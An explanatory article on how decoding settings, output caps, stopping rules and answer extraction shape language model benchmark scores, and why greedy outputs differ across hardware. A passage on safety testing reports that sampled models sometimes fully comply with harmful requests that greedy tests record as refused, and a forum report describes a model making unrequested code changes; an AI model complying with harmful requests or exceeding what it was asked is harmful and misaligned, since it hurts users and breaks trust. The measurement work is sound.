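# Greedy decoding, output limits and stopping rules in language model benchmarks: effects on reproducibility and fairness

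## How a benchmark answer is generated, stopped and scored

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators give the questions to a model, collect its responses and report the share that are correct. The same model can score differently depending on the settings that control text generation, including the decoding method, output limit and stopping rule. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable next piece of text. An output limit caps the length of a response, and a stopping rule specifies what ends it before that limit.

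A question from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, illustrates the whole process. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the set, which has 8,500 problems written by people, each requiring two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The reference solution halves 48 to get 24, adds the two months together and, in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, ends with the line "#### 72". That copy sets aside 1,319 questions for evaluation, so each is worth a little under 0.08 percentage points.

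### From question to prompt

An evaluation harness is software that builds prompts, requests responses and scores them. A widely used one, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, covers more than 60 benchmarks, including GSM8K. The harness sends each prompt to separate software that runs the trained model and generates text. This is either an inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, or a company's hosted service.

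The prompt depends on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so evaluators put worked examples before the question to give it a pattern to follow. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives eight examples as the standard number for GSM8K. A model also trained to follow instructions can be given Natalia's question without examples, usually with a request to end its answer with a set phrase.

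### Choosing one token

Models read and produce text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

In this formula, z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the evaluator sets. Suppose the response has reached "Natalia sold 48/2 =" and there are only three candidates for the next token, with invented logits of 3, 2 and 1.

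| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 96 | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 12 | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the relative probabilities of tokens but not their ranking. The odds of one token against another are exp((z_i − z_j)/T), where z is a token's logit and T is the temperature. If the logit for "24" is 1 higher than the logit for "96", "24" is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-ranked token.

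Greedy decoding picks "24" every time. Evaluators usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. That would make the formula divide by zero, so engines handle 0 as a special case. vLLM switches to greedy decoding and turns top-p off. It also rejects requests for several greedy responses to the same prompt, which should be identical anyway.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it would produce a wrong number, "96" or "12", about one time in three. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With T at 1 and top-p at 0.9, "24" alone is not enough, but "24" and "96" together reach 91.0%, so "12" is excluded. The probabilities of the two remaining tokens are then rescaled to 73.1% and 26.9%. With top-p at 0.6, only "24" remains, so sampling gives the same result as greedy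 decoding at this step.

### The loop and its exits

The engine appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text to get new logits. It repeats this for every token of the response. If the engine draws "96" at one step, the model continues from "48/2 = 96", and the rest of the solution may also go wrong. The loop doesn't check whether the answer is complete, and it usually ends in one of three ways.

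Generation normally stops when the model outputs the end-of-sequence token, a special token that models learn in training to produce at the end of a response. It has a logit at every step, like any other token, so temperature and top-p affect it too. An evaluator can also set the engine to ignore this token and keep generating, as vLLM allows.

A stop string is text that the evaluator chooses in advance, and generation ends as soon as it appears in the output. Many GSM8K set-ups need one because a base model, after eight worked examples and a solution to Natalia's problem, may go on to invent another question. The original GSM8K task in the LM Evaluation Harness therefore had "Question:" among its stop strings, and Hugging Face kept that design for its leaderboard of open models. By default, vLLM removes the stop string from the text it returns.

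The last way a response can end is by reaching the generation cap, the maximum number of new tokens allowed in one response. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, notes that the cap is called max_new_tokens in one common interface and max_tokens in another, and that it is a setting of the harness rather than the model. The engine stops at the cap, even in mid-sentence. The default in vLLM's sampling settings is 16 tokens, which would cut off the solution to the Natalia problem near the end of its first sentence, leaving 24 as the last number in the text. The truncation rate is the share of responses that end at the cap.

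Output caps matter most for reasoning models, which produce long working before the final answer. This working counts towards the cap, so a response can reach the cap before any answer appears. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) capped responses at 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for other models.

Along with the text, the engine or service returns a finish reason, a short code for what ended the response. Providers use different codes, as seen in OpenAI's *Completions*, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and the output fields of vLLM.

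| Exit | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Anthropic | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | stop | STOP | end_turn | stop, with an empty stop_reason field |
| Stop string | stop | STOP | stop_sequence | stop, with the string in the stop_reason field |
| Generation cap | length | MAX_TOKENS | max_tokens | length |

An evaluator who has only OpenAI's or Google's finish-reason code cannot tell whether the model ended the response or a stop string cut it short. Translating these codes can also lose some detail. A library described in NVIDIA's *Enum Finish Reason* converts several providers' codes into one common set, in which OpenAI's "stop" and Anthropic's "end_turn" both become "Complete".

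Less often, generation stops because the prompt and response together fill the context window, the most text that a model can handle at once. Anthropic has a separate code for this, but vLLM reports it as "length", so a count of "length" codes in vLLM can include responses that never reached the output cap. A response that finishes normally may also contain no answer. Anthropic warns that its Claude models sometimes return an empty response with the code "end_turn", most often after using a tool.

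### From text to a verdict

Suppose the response to Natalia's question ends "The answer is 72." Before the harness can score it, code called an answer extractor must pick the final answer out of the text. In the LM Evaluation Harness, the extractor is a chain of filters between the raw response and the scorer. A sample filter in its documentation searches for "The answer is" and captures the run of digits, commas and full stops that follows.

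Applied to Natalia's response, that pattern captures "72.", including the full stop, because it must accept full stops to match decimals. A later step must strip the punctuation before the comparison with 72. This matters when the scorer requires an exact match, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does for GSM8K. In another GSM8K problem, the task is to calculate Mrs. Lim's revenue from selling milk. "The answer is $616" is correct, but the sample pattern doesn't match it because the dollar sign comes between the phrase and the digits.

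Verma describes an extraction rule that accepts only a number after the "####" marker, so it rejects correct answers in any other format. Another rule takes the last number in the text, so it would extract 24 instead of 72 from "She sold 72 clips, 24 of them in May." LM Evaluation Harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* lists a mismatch between filter and output format among the first things to check when a score looks odd. According to Lambert, some evaluators now use a second language model to extract answers because it can handle more formats.

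The extractor also hides the difference between a wrong answer and an unfinished one. If the output limit cuts off the solution to the Natalia problem after the first sentence, the last-number rule returns 24 and the scorer records an ordinary mistake. The "####" rule returns nothing, which also scores zero. Only the finish reason would show that the limit cut the answer off.

A scorer that checks only the final answer gives no credit or penalty for the working. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and such a scorer marks these correct. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the harness can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without generating a response. This method needs no stopping rule or answer extraction, but it tests something narrower than a written solution.

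The benchmark score is the average of the verdicts over all questions. Evaluators using greedy decoding usually generate one response per question, as Cobbe and colleagues did when they scored their baseline models at temperature 0. With sampling, the verdict on a question can change from one response to the next, so evaluators estimate pass@1, the probability that a single response is correct. If three of four sampled responses to Natalia's question give the correct answer, 72, the estimate for that question is 0.75.

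Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Lambert gives the usual estimator, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of responses generated, c is the number that are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. When k is 1, the estimate is c/n, the average accuracy. The number of responses affects how precise the estimate is, while temperature, top-p and the output cap affect the probability being estimated. A pass@1 figure therefore describes a model at particular settings. LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* sets the default at one run per question, so evaluators have to choose to average over more.

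### Three senses of reproducing a result

When a second laboratory repeats an evaluation, "the same result" can mean that every response matches the original token for token. Even greedy decoding does not guarantee this, because rounding error can reverse the order of two nearly equal logits when the hardware changes. Anyone tracing a software fault needs an exact match, because a single changed token can alter everything after it.

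A weaker requirement is that each question receives the same verdict. The second laboratory's model may word the solution to Natalia's problem differently, as long as the extracted answer gets the same mark as before, right or wrong. This is enough for studying which problems a model fails on.

Most published comparisons need only the same average score within a stated error, which is a weaker requirement still. Two runs can each get 1,200 of the 1,319 questions right and still disagree on 40 of them, if each run gets 20 right that the other gets wrong. A paper has to specify whether its stated error covers variation between repeated runs on the same questions, the uncertainty from having only 1,319 questions, or both. Verma draws a similar three-way division, except that his middle level requires task outcomes within a chosen tolerance, without requiring identical verdicts.

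A score is reproducible if another laboratory can obtain it again. A fair comparison also needs settings that do not favour one model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators disagree on whether this means using the same settings for every model or the best settings for each. A very low output limit applied to every model could give exactly the same scores on every run and still put whichever model writes longer solutions at a disadvantage.

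## What greedy decoding measures compared with sampling

Greedy decoding tests one response to each question, while sampling estimates how often the model's responses are correct. The two methods can give very different scores for the same model on the same question.

Suppose a question has three possible first tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Every response that starts with A is wrong, and every response that starts with B or C is right. Greedy decoding picks A, so it scores 0 on every run. Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks B or C 60% of the time, so pass@1 is 0.60.

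If only A led to the right answer, greedy decoding would score 1 and pass@1 would be 0.40. Greedy decoding turns the probability of a correct answer into a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the single most probable path leads to the right answer. Over a whole benchmark, questions that greedy decoding scores too high may offset those it scores too low, but they won't necessarily balance.

Sampling at a lower temperature gives a result between those of greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1. In the original example, pass@1 falls from 0.60 at temperature 1 to 0.56 at temperature 0.6 and 0.21 at temperature 0.1, because A's share of the probability grows as the temperature falls.

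Greedy decoding may not produce the most probable complete response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.40 or B with probability 0.35, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Each response starting with A has a probability of 0.20, against 0.35 for the response starting with B, but greedy decoding still chooses A because it compares only the probabilities of the next token.

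A third method, majority voting, samples many responses and grades only the most common final answer. With enough samples, it would score 1 on this question, since 60% of responses give the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the first major reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports both pass@1 and a majority vote over 64 responses for AIME 2024. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year.

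### Random error in the score

A sampled response to question i is correct with probability p_i, so its mark of 0 or 1 has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging K independent responses divides this variance by K. Averaging over n questions then gives the sampling variance of the benchmark score:

Var(score) = (1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/K

The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the score typically moves from one run to the next. If every question had a p_i of 0.6, as in the example, the standard deviations in percentage points would be:

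| Benchmark size | 1 response per question | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions (one year of AIME) | 8.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,319 questions (GSM8K) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Evaluators see errors of about this size in practice. *Light-R1* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes differences of over 3 points between runs of the same model when it sampled 16 or fewer responses per question. With 64 responses, its evaluations matched other developers' published scores to within about 1 point. In *LongR* (2026), the same version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 36.23, 37.77 and 35.79 on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the random draws.

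Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so it removes the variance that sampling causes, though hardware can still cause small differences between runs. The lower variance makes it attractive to evaluators who can generate only one response per question.

Greedy decoding does not remove the uncertainty from having few questions. If the n questions are a random sample of all those the benchmark could have included, a greedy score of s has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 70%, that is 8.4 points on 30 questions and 1.3 points on 1,319. Repeated runs can't be used to estimate this error because they all use the same questions.

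Averaging many sampled responses can reduce even this uncertainty. Suppose p_i is 0.9 for half of 30 questions and 0.5 for the other half, for an average of 70%. With 64 responses per question, the standard error from both sources is 3.8 points, less than half that of a greedy score of 70%. Greedy marks are all 0 or 1, so they vary more from question to question than the underlying probabilities do. A greedy score can therefore be a less precise estimate than a sampled average of how a model would do on new questions, even if the greedy score is the same on every run.

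### Greedy decoding against unrestricted sampling

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured the gap between greedy decoding and sampling on models that predate today's reasoning models. The seven main models were GPT-4-Turbo and six open-weight models of 6 to 34 billion parameters. For sampling, they set both temperature and top-p to 1.0, so each token was drawn with the probability the model assigned it. They drew 128 responses per question on GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems, graded by running the code) and 16 or 32 on the other benchmarks.

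| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 82.9 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

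Greedy decoding scored higher in all 14 comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.7 to 11.5 points on GSM8K and from 5.5 to 26.7 points on HumanEval. It was at most 2.9 points on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MixEval, which asks for short answers. Song and colleagues attribute this stability to the narrow range of possible answers.

The exception was AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to 805 open-ended requests. Sampling averaged higher for six of the seven models, though for four of the seven the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between sampled runs. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's requests are simpler and more often ask for information, whereas more than half of those in Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark, involve coding and debugging.

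On Arena-Hard, the decoding method also changed which of two models scored higher. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B had a win rate of 23.7% and Llama-3-8B had 23.5%. With sampling, Llama-3-8B led 18.4% to 16.1%. Sampling therefore reversed a lead of only 0.2 percentage points and produced one of 2.3 points.

Greedy decoding and sampling can give very different results on the same question. In one GSM8K problem, Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended. He has to attend at least six, so he can miss at most four. Qwen2-7B answered correctly with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled responses were wrong.

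Song and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning, but the reasoning in the greedy solution was also faulty. The model worked out that each class costs $6, subtracted that 6 from 10 and concluded that Manny could miss four classes. It should have subtracted a number of classes instead of a price, and the answer was right only because both numbers were 6. The pass@1 of 0.11 is a better measure of the model's ability to solve this question than the greedy score of 1.

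In this study, Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 2.50 points between sampled runs. Its average was 64.4% over 1,319 questions, so independent responses could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.32 points. Either the responses within each run were not independent or something else changed between runs, so the study's standard deviations are a poor guide to the noise another evaluator should expect.

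### Was this a fair test of sampling?

Song and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which is reasonable because these settings leave the model's probabilities unchanged and need no tuning. But they also keep thousands of very improbable tokens available, and a long solution gives many chances to draw one. If each token carried a 0.2% risk of ruining the solution, 26% of 150-token solutions would fail for that reason alone. A lower temperature or top-p would remove much of this risk.

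Sampling should do the most harm on tasks where one wrong symbol breaks the answer, such as code, and HumanEval did have the largest gaps. The study also varied the temperature for Llama-3-8B. At 1.5, the model scored poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval but still did fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

Developers often recommend narrower sampling. Qwen's *Quickstart*, a guide to the Qwen3 models, suggests a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, which limits the draw to the 20 most probable tokens, when the model answers without long working. The study's settings were far from these recommendations. However, Qwen3 is a later generation than the Qwen2 models in the study, so the advice doesn't show which settings would have been best for Qwen2. In the main results, greedy decoding beat unrestricted sampling on most tasks for the seven models, but those results don't show how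 it would have compared with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Later work, such as the temperature sweeps of Hochlehnert and colleagues, tested ranges of settings more widely.

A later comparison on code found almost no difference. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had each model write a program from a description, summarise the program as a new description and write another program from that summary, repeating the cycle until the code failed its tests. They ran 13 models five times on the programming benchmark MBPP Plus. The models averaged 6.38 successful rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, out of a maximum of 10.

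This result is hard to compare directly with the HumanEval gaps. It counts rounds, and an average over 13 models can hide opposite differences between the methods in individual models. The models were also newer, and several were much better at programming. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the right tokens will write much the same program with greedy decoding or sampling, which may also be why GPT-4-Turbo had the smallest gaps in the 2024 study. The two methods performed equally well, so Fang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main experiments because it is easier to reproduce.

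### Repeatable results and valid ones

Reproducibility is the strongest argument for greedy decoding. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured the reproducibility of safety refusals by giving 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A second language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

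For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a single response's label matched the majority label of all five responses at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Agreement of one response with the majority of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% |

Larsen concludes that one response per request is enough with greedy decoding and that higher temperatures need more. That follows if the aim is to predict the results of more runs at the same setting. The study calls the majority label the "ground truth", but the label comes from the same model at the same temperature, so it can't show whether that temperature was suitable. In the example with tokens A, B and C, greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer on every run, while sampling gives its majority answer, which is correct, in only 60% of runs.

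The distinction matters for safety tests because many users run models with sampling. A greedy test can record only refusals for a request that the model would sometimes fulfil at a temperature of 1. Across the four models, Larsen found 454 model-request pairs with at least one fully compliant response. The median expected number of attempts needed before the model complied was only two. That figure pools all four temperatures, so it does not describe any one of them.

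Even the 98.7% depends partly on the labelling model. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to 81 of the 876 requests received differing labels. For at least nine of those requests, all five responses were identical, but the labelling model gave them different labels.

### Repetition loops in reasoning models

Greedy decoding has a more serious problem with reasoning models, which can repeat the same passage until they reach the output cap. These models restate the question, check earlier steps and start again during their long working, so the most probable continuation can lead back to text they have already written.

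In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models loop on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a cap of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 units of text at least 20 times. At temperature 0, every reasoning model they tested looped on some responses.

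| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Models looped less as the temperature rose, and most looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its greedy responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating a sentence about how to present it.

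At these rates, a greedy score for a reasoning model partly measures its tendency to loop. If none of the looping responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B contained an answer, its greedy accuracy could not exceed 24%, even if it could solve more of the problems at a higher temperature. A comparison at temperature 0 would also favour QwQ-32B over R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of the same size, partly because QwQ-32B loops far less often.

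### Why the loops occur

Both OpenThinker3 models learned by distillation, training on the written reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B loops in 4% of responses, and a perfect copy would do the same. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loops to errors in what the smaller models learned, and they propose two ways such errors lead to loops.

In the first case, the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step backwards is easy. Suppose the larger model moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier point with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding then always moves forward. Suppose the smaller model can't tell which of five possible forward steps is right, so it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each step 0.14, while the step back keeps its 0.3. The step back is now the most probable option, so greedy decoding takes it every time.

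Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model to find its way through a network with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong branches, accuracy was near zero with greedy decoding and 72.25% at a temperature of 1. But those sampled routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a "stopgap" that breaks the loops but does not correct the errors in the model's probabilities.

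The second way needs only small errors. When several next steps are equally good, a trained model will give a slightly higher probability to one of them, usually the same one each time it returns to that point. Greedy decoding then chooses that step every time. In another version of the network task, greedy accuracy was 44.43%, and sampling raised it to about 99% with routes of nearly the ideal length.

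A trace from a real model fits the first explanation. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how letters form a word until it was stuck in a loop. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. A judging model found a useful new insight in 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations but in only one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

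Once a loop has started, it tends to strengthen itself. *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on interrupting loops, describes a state in which the next token becomes highly predictable and the loop becomes hard to escape. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) observed the start of this state in a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. As the loop began, the probability of the top token jumped and uncertainty over the next token fell almost to zero. At that point sampling has few alternatives to draw, so a higher temperature probably does more to prevent loops than to end them.

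Sampling doesn't prevent all loops. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. They ran open-weight models with moderate sampling settings and hosted models with their default settings. The looping rate was 62.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, the last two with extended reasoning on. On AIME 2025, no model in the study had a looping rate above 10%. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.

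Pipis and colleagues found that larger models within a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and size. Their data differ less than their conclusions. In the LoopBench results, looping in the distilled Qwen models falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3 family it stays between 27% and 31% from 8 to 32 billion. Larger size seems to reduce looping in some families, and training matters at least as much.

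### What developers recommend

Developers of reasoning models had warned against greedy decoding before this research appeared. The reasons *DeepSeek-R1* gives for avoiding it in evaluations are more repetition and large swings in score between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training.

In the three-token example, such a swing could arise if further training lowered the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.36 and raised that of B from 0.35 to 0.39. Pass@1 would rise only from 0.60 to 0.64, but the greedy score would jump from 0 to 1 because B would now be the top-ranked token. A developer tracking greedy scores would see a large improvement even though the model had barely changed.

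DeepSeek's evaluators instead used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and averaged over several responses per question: 64 each for AIME and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), 16 for the MATH benchmark and eight for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek advises users, including those running benchmarks, to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". It also advises evaluators to run several tests and average the results.

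Qwen is blunter, saying "DO NOT use greedy decoding" for Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes long working before it answers. It cites worse performance and endless repetition. It recommends the same temperature and top-p as DeepSeek, with a top-k of 20. For the later Qwen3-2507 models, it also suggests a presence penalty to reduce repetition, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. High values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse, so the penalty can itself change a benchmark score.

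Others have found the same thing as the developers, which matters because developers have an interest in recommending settings that show their models at their best. *Light-R1* reports that models with long reasoning generally do better with sampling than with greedy decoding, and the loop rates that Pipis and colleagues measured give a clear reason why. In 2024, Song and colleagues had found that greedy decoding usually did better. The later comparisons used newer models and narrower sampling.

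Some newer recommendations go up to a temperature of 1.0. The Qwen3.6 documentation recommends this for reasoning tasks, even without thinking mode. PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, on the model's Hugging Face page, that the documentation gives this advice in two places, once with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, and once with a top-p of 1.0 and a top-k of 40. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the developer's advice and still test the model with different settings.

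Google's AI Studio, a tool for trying out its models, has told users that Gemini 3 works best at its default temperature of 1.0 and that lower values may affect reasoning. A user who quotes this advice in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, strongly disagrees and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro makes many unrequested changes to code at 1.0. This is one user's experience, without measurements, but it concerns a task where consistency may matter more than solving a hard problem. Some hosted services ignore or reject a temperature of 0, so evaluators cannot test its effect on those models.

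## Why greedy decoding gives different outputs on different machines

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but the same model and prompt often produce different text when the only change is the type of GPU (the processor that runs the model) or the batch size (the number of requests the GPU handles at once). Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum depends on the order of the additions, and hardware and batch size change that order. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal logits is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the output from different text.

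### How the order of additions changes a sum

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

The number formats computers use are binary and keep more digits. Most language models run in BF16, which takes half the memory of the older FP32 format but is much less precise.

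| Format | Bits per number | Bits for the fraction | Gap between 1 and the next larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 |

Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In FP32, the order doesn't change this total, but it does change the last digits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

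### How batch size and hardware change the order

Each logit is the result of many sums, with thousands of terms each, computed across the model's layers. A GPU computes these sums with kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. When a batch contains many requests, a kernel can give each GPU core whole sums to work on. When the batch is small, doing this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The terms in a request's sums can therefore be grouped differently depending on how many other requests share the batch.

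The engine may also switch kernels, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM and SGLang choose kernels and their settings based on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch.

Changing the GPU has a similar effect. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 with NVIDIA's standard library on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. None gave bit-identical results on all three. The library selects different kernels for each type, and the GPUs' specialised matrix units round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Splitting a model across several GPUs adds another sum, because each GPU computes only part of a result. Different inference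 engines and attention kernels also add numbers in different orders.

### How a tiny difference changes the text

A rounding difference affects greedy decoding only if it changes which token ranks first. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced one such case by running the same prompt repeatedly through Qwen3-8B on an H100. At step 280, one logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, which swapped the top two tokens. Neighbouring BF16 values of that size are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step was enough to cause the swap.

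Yuan and colleagues show a similar swap between the two most likely candidates. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often tokens come this close. Over 2.6 million positions in greedy responses, the typical gap between the top two logits was large, with a median of 4 to 19 depending on the model. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and in BF16, switching GPUs typically changed the gap by 0.063. Their model of the process multiplies the chance that the gap is smaller than the change by one half, since only a change in one direction reverses the order. If that gives a probability p of a swap at each token, the chance of at least one swap in a response of L tokens is:

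P(texts differ) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

The BF16 figures give a p of about 0.3%, at which 45% of 200-token responses and 95% of 1,000-token responses would differ between two GPUs. The estimate is rough, but across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5. The same calculation also explains why reasoning models, whose responses run to thousands of tokens, almost always produce different texts.

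Switching number formats on the same GPU can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16. This switch can happen unnoticed because serving software may convert a model to its own default format. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, produced different texts for 59 of 100 GSM8K prompts. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed.

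After a swap, the two responses can differ greatly. In 24 of the 59 pairs, they differed in length, by up to 236 tokens. For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the change of format turned 19% of GSM8K answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

However, outputs with different wording often get the same score. When Du and colleagues ran an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval, only 26.2% of its programs were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome.

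### Server load or thread timing

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He argues that random timing is not the main cause of varying outputs, though it is a common explanation. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if it adds each result to a total as soon as the thread finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. Some kernels do add results this way, but a language model generating text normally uses none of them. In one of his tests, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical bits every time.

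In his account, the main cause is server load, which changes the batch size. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can change with the size of the batch. An engine that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same outputs. But users of a shared service can't see or control the other requests, so the batch size varies unpredictably for them. An evaluator with a private server can face the same problem, because a harness may send hundreds of requests at once and the engine regroups them as some finish and others start.

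To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, with a Qwen3 model that has 235 billion parameters. The run produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

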